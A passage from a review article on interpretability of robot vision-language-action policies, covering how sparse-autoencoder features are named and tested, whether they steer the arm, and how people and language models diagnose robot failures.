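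The concepts may also be poor candidates for what a network uses. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "bathtub" assumes that the network can recognise toilets and bathtubs more easily than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on features from a standard image network. On a scale that adjusts for how common each label is, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. For bathrooms, all five of the most important concepts in the explanation were harder to learn than the scene. The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because the scene classifier had trained specifically on them, but a network that can hardly detect shower screens probably isn't using them to detect bathrooms.

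People also can't use a very long list of names, even though a longer list can only increase coverage. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people concept-based explanations and asked which of the concepts were present in a picture. With 8 concepts to check, people recognised 72% of those present, and with 32 they recognised 57%. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts.

These experiments all concern image classifiers. Names for a robot's features should have the same weakness if they come from recordings of one table in one room, so it is important to test each name on recordings that weren't used to choose it.

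### How MIND names a feature

Ahmed and colleagues built such a test into their method, MIND. They fix the list of concepts before looking at any activations. The list contains state concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decision concepts, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator then labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it.

A feature fires when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and Ahmed and colleagues try four fractions between 0 and 30%. Two numbers describe how well the firings fit a concept:

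precision = firings during which the concept is true / all firings

recall = firings during which the concept is true / all cases in which the concept is true

A feature can take a concept's name if it fires at least 50 times and identifies the concept with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same requirements on held-out recordings, where the firings must also come from at least five runs, with no more than half from any single run.

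Because the bar for recall is low, a feature can get a name that is much too broad. Suppose that in 1,000 frames the gripper is about to close, and a feature fires in 60 frames, including 55 of those. Its precision is 0.92 and its recall is 0.055, so it can be named "gripper closes next" even though it is off in more than 94% of the frames where the gripper is about to close. Perhaps it fires only when the gripper is about to close on a thin rim. Removing the feature to stop the gripper from closing early might then change nothing with most objects.

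### Half the concepts and few of the features

LingBot-VLA is a policy for two-armed robots. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on lifting a pot, which takes both arms, and on pressing a bell, which takes one. Each task had a list of 74 concepts. They trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different random starting points. For comparison, they applied the same naming rule to the layer's single coordinates, random directions, and SAE features with shuffled concept labels.

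| What they tried to name | Lifting a pot: concepts named (of which states) | Pressing a bell: concepts named (of which states) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, first start | 37 (9) | 16 (5) |
| SAE features, second start | 39 (10) | 23 (4) |
| Single coordinates, when high | 29 (4) | 12 (3) |
| Single coordinates, when low | 22 (4) | 14 (3) |
| Random directions | 14 (4) | 12 (2) |
| SAE features with shuffled labels | none | none |

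Concept coverage was 37 to 39 out of 74 for the pot (about half) and 16 to 23 out of 74 for the bell (between a fifth and a third). The bell's coverage may be lower partly because the list includes concepts for both arms, and one arm had nothing to do. Random directions covered 14 concepts for the pot and 12 for the bell. They covered this many because much of this part of the network tracks the upcoming movement, so almost any direction carries some information about motion. The SAE has a clearer advantage over random directions for states of the pot task, such as contact between a gripper and the pot.

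"Half" also means half of what engineers thought to list. LingBot-VLA's list describes the grippers, their contact with the object and the motion of the arms. Such a list has no separate entry for the camera's viewpoint or for movements tied to fixed coordinates, like those Grant and colleagues injected into π0.5, so coverage could reach 100% without revealing either.

Ahmed and colleagues report both concepts and features for a real robot arm that ran π0.5 and had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The SAE for the model's vision-language backbone had 8,192 features, and the one for the action expert had 4,096. The network processes its input as tokens, each of which stands for a word of the instruction, a patch of the image or a part of the coming action. The counts of concepts and features depend on which tokens one examines.

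| Where the features fire | SAE features with a name (concepts covered) | Single coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, last word of the instruction: states | 24 (11) | 0 | 0 |
| Backbone, last word of the instruction: next action | 4 (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Backbone, image patches | 122 (11) | 2 (2) | 78 (4) |
| Action expert, one token | 5 (5) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Action expert, all action tokens | 61 (22) | 942 (23) | 3,231 (21) |

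The 24 features are 0.3% of the backbone's dictionary, and the 122 features for image patches are 1.5%. The three backbone rows together contain at most 150 distinct features, or 1.8%. In the last row, thousands of random directions also pass the test. A single pattern of activity there accounts for a third of all variation and is enough to tell whether the hand is open or closed, so an SAE feature can easily get a name in that row.

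The unnamed 98% of features may still be meaningful. The robot had only five held-out attempts at each task, so a feature had to fire in all five to keep its name. A feature for carrying the lid would lose its name if the robot dropped the pot in one attempt and never got to the lid. Other features may respond to something that isn't on the list.

Concepts without a feature of their own may still be present in the network. Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes to detect each concept and evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen case where the concept is true higher than one where it is false. The median AUROC in the backbone was 0.998 for the stove task. By this measure, they found every concept in both parts of the policy.

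That standard is too generous, because a successful probe on the backbone is only weak evidence that training gave the policy the concept. On a copy of π0.5 with random, untrained weights, the same probes still had a median of 0.87 in the backbone. The untrained network has learned nothing about pots, but it receives the camera image and the robot's joint positions, and a probe can decode a good deal from those. In the untrained action expert, the probes did no better than chance.

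Position alone can't explain some of the features MIND names. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated the objects, then looked for features that fire on the image patches showing a particular object. A feature named for the basket had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for a guess based only on the patch's position in the image. So π0.5 has a feature that follows the basket itself, but naming that feature doesn't show whether the arm depends on it.

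### Do the named features move the arm?

Ahmed and colleagues tested features for fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA by clamping each feature at one and a half times its highest recorded value while the robot ran. The arm moved as named for twelve of the concepts. For those twelve, at most 25% of steps went in the named direction without the clamp, and at least 92% did with it. After twenty steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from where it would otherwise have been. Clamping other features, or adding a random vector of the same size, raised the share of steps in the named direction by at most 8 percentage points.

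In the two weaker cases, both downward movements, the share rose from about 35% to 68% and 54%. Adding together all the features named for moving down raised it to 100% in both cases. The policy seems to spread this decision over several features, so removing only one might not prevent the movement.

This is strong evidence that the features can move the arm, but weaker evidence that they normally do, because the clamp holds them above any value recorded during SAE training. Ahmed and colleagues did not clamp features for states, such as "the bowl is grasped", or repeat the test on the real arm.

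In π0.5, clamping features had the opposite effect to what their names suggest. Ahmed and colleagues tested a feature named for moving in the +x direction. Its firing reliably predicted that the arm was about to move that way. When they clamped it, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they clamped random features.

They then calculated which change to the activations would push the arm furthest in the +x direction. All nine named decision features they tested pointed slightly away from the change that would produce their named action. Four probes trained directly on labelled examples did too, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. A feature whose label was −x, but whose precision had been too low for it to be named, pushed the arm towards +x on every step when clamped, and the robot stopped completing its task.

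A house with a thermostat shows a similar reversal. A hot radiator is a reliable sign of a cold house, because the thermostat turns the radiator up when the house is cold, but turning it up makes the house warmer. Something similar could happen in π0.5 if one part of the network counteracts a movement that another part started. No experiment has tested this explanation, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal only to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions.

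They also maintain that the name isn't an error, since the feature fires before the movement and affects it along the named axis. That is a fair defence of the name as a description, but it would badly mislead anyone using the feature as a control. An engineer who wanted the arm to reach further in the +x direction would turn up the feature called "+x", and the arm would go the other way. Better naming can't prevent this, because the feature with the best name is the one that works backwards, and only an intervention reveals that it does.

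### Detecting a failure without identifying it

MIND is meant to detect when a robot is failing and explain why. A monitor records which named features are on, how long they have been on and how often they switch. It learns from labelled successes and failures which patterns precede a failure.

On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor that used named features separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.991. A monitor that used the full activations had 0.988, which is a tie given the sample of 77 failures and 88 successes. At the chosen alarm threshold, the named-feature monitor caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms on 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for the full-activation monitor. It typically reacted 10 steps after things went wrong, rather than 25. On the real robot, neither of the two main monitors was clearly better than chance, because the operator stopped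 most failing attempts within about two seconds.

The simulated result shows that the named features contain enough information to detect that something is wrong. It doesn't show that the names are right, because the monitor uses only the features' activity and would raise the same alarms if someone shuffled the names.

Identifying the type of failure does depend on the names, and the results were poor. When an alarm goes off, a language model receives the list of named features that were on or off and writes a short diagnosis. In one run, it wrote that the policy had decided five times to close the gripper, although no lasting feature for a closed gripper ever came on. Its statements about grasping, holding, placing and movement agreed with the record 85 to 89% of the time on OpenVLA. But it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

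A fixed rule that used the same record was right in 16 of the 48 cases, so the language model wasn't the main obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the list lacks the concepts needed to tell one type of failure from another. On the real robot, the diagnosis was right for three of the eight stove failures they could score. It often confused a lid the robot never grasped with one it failed to place, because features named for holding the lid came on briefly even when the hand was empty.

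A list can cover many concepts and still omit the few that a repair depends on. The policy itself may also confuse an empty hand with one holding the lid, which could explain why the robot fails. The record alone doesn't show whether a feature is misnamed or the policy represents the situation incorrectly.

### Are most features memorized?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about what VLAs represent. They started from features rather than a list of concepts, drawing 20 at random from each of six layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA models. They then watched the recordings in which each feature was most active, and counted it as interpretable if its activity consistently coincided with an event or visual state they could identify.

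By this measure, 95 of the 120 features were interpretable, a feature coverage of 79%. That is far above MIND's few percent, mainly because the labellers could use any description they liked. They also judged the fit by eye and did not have to test it on new recordings.

But most of what they could identify was very specific. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it follows the same kind of event across many tasks and scenes, and memorized if it belongs to a particular recording, scene or narrow variant of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand, fitted a classifier to those labels for each dataset and applied it to thousands more:

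| Policy and training data | Features classified | Memorized |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 simulated tasks) | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (real robots, over 1,500 tasks in the sample) | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 99.6% |

A memorized feature can be easy to understand. One feature in the DROID model was strongest when the robot grasped chess pieces in a particular office. A person can recognise and describe that situation, but nobody has a word for it or would think to mention it when correcting the robot. Its category utility is too low to justify a name because it applies to so few cases. High feature coverage that includes features like this doesn't help much with corrections in everyday terms.

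The general features are closer to how people describe an action. One was active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When Swann and colleagues amplified it, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. When they amplified another, which was normally active while the robot carried something, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. They also warn that many features with equally clear meanings had little or no predictable effect.

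The classifier probably exaggerates memorization. For example, it mistakenly labeled a feature in the DROID model as memorized, even though the feature fired when the robot grasped a lid, whether the lid was metal, glass, plastic or paper. The feature was active in 116 of the 135 runs whose instructions mentioned a lid, and "lid" is the kind of everyday category that people use in naming.

The reason lies in the formula. For DROID, the classifier computes

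score = −1.78 + 0.74 × onsets + 2.36 × coverage + 0.35 × strength − 1.04 × duration

and converts the score into a probability that the feature is general. Onsets are the number of times the feature switches on in a run, coverage is the share of all runs in which it is active, strength is its average activation and duration is how much of the run it stays on for. The lid feature switched on once per run, was active in 22.6% of runs and stayed on for nearly the whole run. Its score comes to about −1.5, which is a probability of 18%. With the other values unchanged, it would have to be active in about 87% of all runs to count as general, and no dataset of household tasks has that many lids.

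The method penalises features for categories that appear only occasionally, such as most kinds of object. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that it undercounts general features. They put more weight on the comparison between datasets, where the more varied data had more general features, though DROID also had its own classifier. The dataset result agrees with the experiments in which more varied training reduced shortcuts.

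*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) has since extended the approach to seven policies, including some that predict future scenes as well as choosing actions. It divides general features into reactive ones, which follow the current situation, and predictive ones, which carry information about what comes next. Predictive features were clearest in a policy that predicts future images before it acts. These labels describe when a feature is informative, but they don't establish whether people have a concept for what it predicts.

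### The dispute between the two studies

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the finding of widespread memorization depends on how Swann and colleagues built their SAEs. Swann and colleagues trained them on the average of all the tokens in a time step, which mixes the image, the instruction and the robot's state. MIND encodes each token separately, names features by a fixed rule and tests the names on new runs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, many general features then appear.

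Swann and colleagues had tried a method similar to MIND's, training SAEs on separate tokens. The features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of being general. But unlike MIND, the researchers still averaged all the patches of each camera image into one vector to save storage. Their result therefore weakens the case that separate tokens are enough to solve the problem, but doesn't refute it.

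Distinguishing the two measures of coverage resolves much of the disagreement. In OpenVLA, MIND found between 28 and 59 features per suite whose names still held from new starting positions, or 0.2 to 0.4% of a dictionary of 16,384. Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% of OpenVLA's features as general. The studies used different layers and definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But MIND's results show only that a small share of features is enough to cover a useful number of concepts, not that a large share is general.

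MIND also leaves the rest of the dictionary unclassified. A feature without a name might be specific to a single recording, or it might follow a general pattern that isn't on the list. To find out which, someone would have to apply both procedures to the same dictionary, then check whether the unnamed features are active across many scenes, correcting for how rare each category is.

### What the dictionary leaves out

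Any figure for feature coverage also depends on the SAE that supplies the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model from different random starts. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across starts. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

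MIND's names were more stable. Two SAEs for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% of the shared features had the same name. This is consistent with the lower figure, because features that pass a strict test are likely to be the ones that follow something real. MIND also uses an older type of SAE that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than the newer one. But feature coverage divides by all the features, including the unstable ones, so its denominator is partly the researcher's choice.

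Even if every feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a name, the features could still miss something the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the robot ran. If the features captured everything important, the robot should have performed as well as before.

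When Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them, π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. OpenVLA's success rate fell from its normal 68% to almost zero at three of four layers and to 35% at the other. Yet the SAEs at those layers accounted for 91% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors accumulate. They found that the arm typically stopped moving and never recovered.

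MIND's SAE for OpenVLA left about 20% of the variation unexplained on one suite. The unexplained part may contain only fine numerical adjustments that a person wouldn't want to name. But a policy can depend on less than 1% of the variation in a layer, so how much of the variation a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how much of the behavior it explains.

### Could single neurons be enough?

Neurons avoid the problem of an arbitrary dictionary, because the network determines how many there are and what they compute. Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed most neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) supports that choice. On a benchmark based on a large study of human judgements, SAE features in vision-language models were considerably more likely than the original neurons to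 have a single meaning.

MIND's comparison of SAE features with neurons gives some reason to doubt that most of a policy's neurons have one main job each. If they did, researchers could name them directly and wouldn't need an SAE. In OpenVLA, no neuron received a name, and for 29 of 30 combinations of concept and layer, the best SAE feature did better than the best neuron, typically with about three times the precision. In the action expert of π0.5, the gap was small, with neurons covering 6 to 8 concepts per task and SAE features 7 to 10. But nearly all of the neurons' concepts applied to the whole planned movement. For decisions about one particular step, neurons covered one concept and SAE features six.

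A neuron that fails MIND's test can still be understandable. It might have one main function that isn't on the list, or perform a listed function with a precision of 0.8 when the rule requires 0.9. Labelling a sample of neurons by hand, as Swann and colleagues did with SAE features, would show how many have a clear meaning that the test misses.

### Can people read the features?

In most of these studies, either a program or the researchers decided what a feature meant. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead relied on the judgments of 377 other people. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture, while others described the feature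 in their own words.

Colin and colleagues tested SAE features from two image classifiers trained on labelled pictures and four foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, sometimes with captions, and serve as a basis for other systems. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger classifier scored 86, while the foundation models, all about the same size as that classifier, scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less on how to describe the foundation models' features.

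This study reports neither kind of coverage. It chose the features that contributed most to each model's classification of a set of pictures, and measured how well people understood them on average. That is closer to what a person repairing a policy needs than a random sample would be, since it leaves out features that hardly affect the output. (It also left out features that were active over more than a tenth of the image patches, which were probably among the hardest to understand.)

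SigLIP, whose encoder π0.5 uses to process camera images, had one of the lowest scores, 71.4. That score doesn't necessarily apply to the robot, because Swann and colleagues found that features in π0.5 follow events such as grasps much more clearly than features in a SigLIP encoder that had not been trained on robot data. Still, the score suggests that starting from a more capable image model won't by itself give a policy features that people can understand, and Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between performance and interpretability across the six models.

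People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task and the lowest agreement between descriptions. An engineer who feels sure of a feature's name should therefore still test it.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but that people can't readily understand. This is possible in theory. Swann and colleagues point out that nothing in the way an SAE learns guarantees that a direction corresponds to a single human concept. They found one feature that was prominent in every run of the DROID model they examined, but they could not work out what it tracked.

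The results also have a more ordinary explanation. The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features' activity was in one part of the picture. When a feature responds to a small area, people can see what is there, but if it responds to half the picture, nine examples may not be enough to show what they have in common, even if it is something simple like "indoors". With only six models, this effect is hard to separate from other differences between them.

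A feature can lack a name because its concept isn't on the list, because the SAE has split or mixed something that would otherwise be clear, because the examples don't show it well, or because people have no concept for it. Existing studies can't reliably distinguish these causes. For the mug robot's features, a concept missing from the list is the easiest cause to check, because an engineer can add "in the left half of the table" and run the naming rule again.

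## Can people tell which concept caused a failure?

An engineer can add "in the left half of the table" to a list of concepts only after suspecting that position matters. Most robot owners will have only a failed run as evidence. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of whether a failed run is enough for people to tell which concept caused the failure.

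One paper gives the example of someone who buys a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in a factory. At home, the owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The robot fails because the mug is glass, but the owner could just as easily blame the table or the mug's location.

### Choosing too many concepts or too few

In a pilot study, five people watched a simulated robot arm fail at tasks such as putting one object on another, and chose the relevant concepts from a list that covered the shape and colour of each object. Each person answered for five tasks, and none picked the right set more often than chance. The standard was demanding, since even two objects, each with a shape and a colour, allow 16 selections.

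Two people chose too many concepts, which Peng and colleagues call over-specification. For the instruction "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", the right answer was the shape of both objects. These people also included concepts such as the flower's colour, because they weren't sure how any of the concepts would affect the robot.

The other three chose too few concepts. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because the goal in front of them was a pan and they didn't consider that it could be something else in another scene. People leave a banana's colour out of a description for a similar reason.

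In both examples, though, the instruction determines the right answer, so someone could get it by reading "blue pan" carefully, without watching the robot. These are mistakes about what the task requires, even though Peng and colleagues present the pilot as a test of whether people can tell why a policy failed. The owner of the mug robot already knows that the task depends on colour, but not that the arm is using position. Even setting aside that it had only five participants, the pilot is therefore weak evidence about diagnosis.

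### Showing a run that would have worked

Peng and colleagues propose to help people by showing them a counterfactual demonstration:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user reports that it failed.
2. The user demonstrates the right behavior once in the same scene.
3. A program edits the starting scene, for example by recolouring or removing an object, and runs the policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
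4. The user sees the failed run and the successful run in the edited scene.
5. The user says whether the edited concept should matter for the task. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the demonstration in which that concept varies, and trains the policy on them.

In symbols, the program chooses the edited scene *s*′ that minimises

Σ_*ij* 1[φ_*ij*(*s*) ≠ φ_*ij*(*s*′)], subject to |*a*′_*t* − *a*_*t*| < ε at every time step *t*

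Here *s* is the original scene and φ_*ij* is concept *j* of object *i*, such as the colour of the mug. The bracket adds 1 for each concept that differs between the original and edited scenes. The policy's action in the edited scene is *a*′, the user's action is *a*, and ε is the largest difference between the two actions that still counts as a match.

The program tries the possible edits one by one. This quickly requires a lot of computation, since an object in the robot arm simulator can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours, which makes 2,349 combinations.

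The search treats the policy as a black box, so it doesn't require names for the policy's internal features. It is also an intervention, so it can identify a feature that drives the policy's behavior.

But the result can mislead if the relevant concept isn't on the list. Suppose the mug robot always fetches the leftmost mug, and the program can recolour or remove objects but can't move them. After somebody swaps the mugs, the robot brings the blue one. Recolouring doesn't fix this, but removing the blue mug does, because the red mug is then the leftmost. The owner reasonably concludes that the blue mug distracts the robot, which is true of this scene, but doesn't learn that the robot chooses mugs by position.

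### What did the main study measure?

The main study had 20 participants, only 10% of whom had worked with machine learning. They gave 240 responses to 12 tasks in three simulated settings: a simple navigation game, a grid of rooms with keys and doors, and the robot arm. In each task, the researchers had changed an object, added a distracting one, or changed something that wasn't on the list of concepts, such as the goal's location. Participants watched the failed run and named the concept they thought was responsible. They then saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered again.

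Their answers were significantly more accurate with the counterfactual in all three settings (*p* < 0.001 in each). The improvement was largest for the robot arm, which had by far the most concepts to choose from.

Some of the improvement may come from the order of the questions. Peng and colleagues call the experiment "between-subject", but the same people answered first without the counterfactual and then with it, so they had a second chance to think about each failure. A group that answered twice without seeing a counterfactual would have shown how much this helped. The chi-squared test also assumes independent answers, but each person answered more than once, so the *p*-values probably make the result look more certain than it is.

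The counterfactual also makes the question much easier, because the two runs start from scenes that differ as little as possible and a participant only has to spot the difference. This is a good reason to use the method, but the improvement shows only that people can recognise a cause when it is isolated for them, and they may be no better at finding one themselves.

The researchers also supplied the list of concepts. When the cause was not on the list, there was no counterfactual to show and the correct answer was "none". Position has the most evidence of any driver of learned policies, but it was one of the causes grouped under "none", so someone could answer correctly without realizing that the goal had moved.

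People did better at judging what *should* matter. The researchers gave them broad goals, such as going to any object, and specific ones, such as going to the blue object. When the goal was specific, people correctly rejected a counterfactual that didn't fit it, such as one with a red object, 79% of the time. The other 21% of the time, they would have told the robot to ignore something that mattered, which can make retraining harmful.

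### A randomised comparison

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) avoided the order problem by randomly assigning 70 people to two groups. Everyone watched an agent in a game-like world fail to make coffee in four scenarios and had to work out what had changed in that world. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so that knowing how to make coffee wouldn't help.

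Both groups saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of the scene the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. A "reverse world model" generated these images by predicting what came before an action, rather than what would follow it as an ordinary world model does.

| What had changed | Correct without the extra images (33 people) | Correct with them (37 people) |
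|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe didn't need was missing | 3% | 27% |
| A necessary object had moved | 33% | 86% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 27% | 62% |
| A necessary object was missing | 42% | 84% |
| All scenarios | 27% | 65% |

Participants chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time (1 in 16). Those who didn't see the extra images did considerably better than that in three scenarios. People can evidently diagnose some failures from behavior alone, at least when they choose from a short list of answers.

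The exception is the object that the recipe didn't need. Only one of 33 people identified its removal, while guessing would have produced about two correct answers. They probably ruled out the true cause because the object had no role in the task. The agent depended on it anyway because it had trained in a single fixed layout. Shortcuts in real policies have the same structure, so this row of the table is the most relevant to someone correcting a robot. Even with the images, almost three-quarters of people got it wrong.

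*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) points to the same tendency in people who watch agents learn. They project the task's goals onto the agent, whose actual goals may differ.

Singh and colleagues trained their agents to be unusually brittle, so the results may not carry over to more capable policies. Their images are also predictions and could be wrong, whereas Peng and colleagues ran the policy in the edited scene to see what it would do.

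### Do explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three other kinds of tools for finding out what a network uses. To teach image classifiers a known shortcut, they added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as having learned the shortcut if adding it to other pictures moved them into that class more than 85% of the time.

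They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other group uninformed. The table gives the median ratings:

| What people saw | Uninformed: normal model / shortcut model | Informed: normal model / shortcut model |
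|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Importance map | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

A rating of 3 is neutral, so no explanation led uninformed people to reject a model with a shortcut. Among informed people, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected such a model.

Importance maps and TCAV seem to have made uninformed people slightly more doubtful of the shortcut model than of the normal one. But the one-point difference may not mean much, because informed people who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model a point *higher* than the normal one. The influential training pictures lowered uninformed people's ratings of both models, which suggests that an explanation can make people warier in general without showing them what is wrong.

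TCAV has the same limitation as a fixed list of concepts. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures how sensitive the model's output is to that concept. The user can confirm a suspicion this way, but won't test for tags without first thinking of them. Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for other concepts did not reveal the shortcut.

The importance maps also worked much better for visible shortcuts. On X-rays of hands, the researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the shortcut, with 1 meaning identical. The scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. Maps for models that did not use the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily blame a tag that had no effect.

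*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. An engineer with a single faulty model can't make that comparison, and a person may not notice a measurable difference between explanations.

Poor explanations can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions, and uninformative explanations made them worse at this than having no explanation. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) concerns a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, with explanations containing material that could persuade people the model was fair. Good explanations may raise trust too. Singh and colleagues' participants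 reported more trust when they had seen the extra images, even though they had just watched the agent fail four times.

### Looking for a pattern in many errors

A single failure has many possible explanations, so looking at several failures together might help. Some tools group a model's errors that seem to have something in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning.

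Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures and described the kind of picture on which the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then found other pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions this way. The share that were correct was 73% for Domino and 49% for PlaneSpot, compared with 35% when students saw a random selection of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

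A description could fit the pictures in a group very well and still be wrong about where the model fails. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for both tools overall. Because the tools look for errors, a group may consist entirely of broccoli on pizza that the model missed, even though the model recognises most other broccoli on pizza. Three students also described what the pictures in each group had in common, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

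Even a correct description of when a model fails doesn't establish why. "It fails when the blue mug is on the left" would pass this test for the mug robot, but so would "it fails in the evening" if the owner only rearranges the table after dinner. Someone still has to vary the mug's position and the time of day separately to find out which one causes the failure.

### Can a machine make the diagnosis?

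Vision-language models can process far more recordings than a person can, but they often miss failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on classifying 2,197 recorded robot attempts as successes or failures. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts are in contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success.

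In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested failure recognition and diagnosis separately. They took successful simulated runs and changed one factor, such as the height of a grasp or the moment when the gripper closes, so they knew the cause of each failure. A model had to judge whether the robot had completed its current step and, if not, explain why.

| Model | Navigation: outcome / cause correct | Manipulation: outcome / cause correct |
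|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% / 39.8% | 57.7% / 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.5% / 29.2% | 54.6% / 33.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.3% / 26.2% | 40.1% / 17.9% |
| RynnBrain-8B | 23.6% / 13.6% | 31.9% / 18.7% |
| RynnBrain after training on such failures | 79.6% / 58.2% | 81.2% / 54.6% |

The general models identified the outcome correctly around half the time and the cause less often. *LabRobFail* (2026) reports a similar gap for robots in chemistry laboratories, with Qwen3-VL-8B scoring 59.5% at detecting failures and 35.9% at classifying them.

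GPT-5.5's 40% on identifying causes is arguably more impressive than its 53% on judging outcomes. Judging an outcome is a yes-or-no question, while a correct diagnosis had to identify the object involved, the relation that failed and the result, which a guess would almost never get right. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't mean that diagnosis is the only weak point. Training helped a lot, but the test used the same seven kinds of change as the training data, so a cause of another kind might still go unrecognised.

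Better procedures also help. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 examine a robot's recordings in chronological order and look for the earliest visible problem. It correctly identified both the stage and the cause in 69 of 80 failures on the first attempt, and in 74 within two attempts. Four of the remaining six involved a slight camera shift, and two involved a change in lighting, although viewpoint and lighting were both among the default options. Xing and colleagues found that camera viewpoint can drive a real robot's policy.

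Without such a task-specific procedure, the best general model that Yu and colleagues tested on a public benchmark chose the right cause in 65.4% of cases. In both errors they illustrate, the model chose a conspicuous later event instead of the mistake that led to it.

Yu and colleagues therefore test the diagnosis by rebuilding the scene in a simulator, and accept it only if the policy succeeds there in at most 70% of runs. This test rejects a diagnosis that leaves out the real difficulty. It can still accept a wrong diagnosis, because the rebuilt scene may contain the true cause under another name.

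A larger problem for policy repair is that "cause" in these benchmarks usually means an event or condition in the run, such as a gripper closing above its target. "It grasped the wrong mug" could fully meet that standard without explaining why the policy chose that mug. To find out why, researchers have to intervene or look inside the policy, which is why Ahmed and colleagues diagnose failures from internal features.

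### When watching can't settle the cause

Sometimes no observer, however skilled, could identify the cause from a recording. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two robot arms opening a locked door. The key springs back when released, so one arm has to turn it while the other pushes the door. The push also has to exceed a force that varies between attempts and that no sensor measures.

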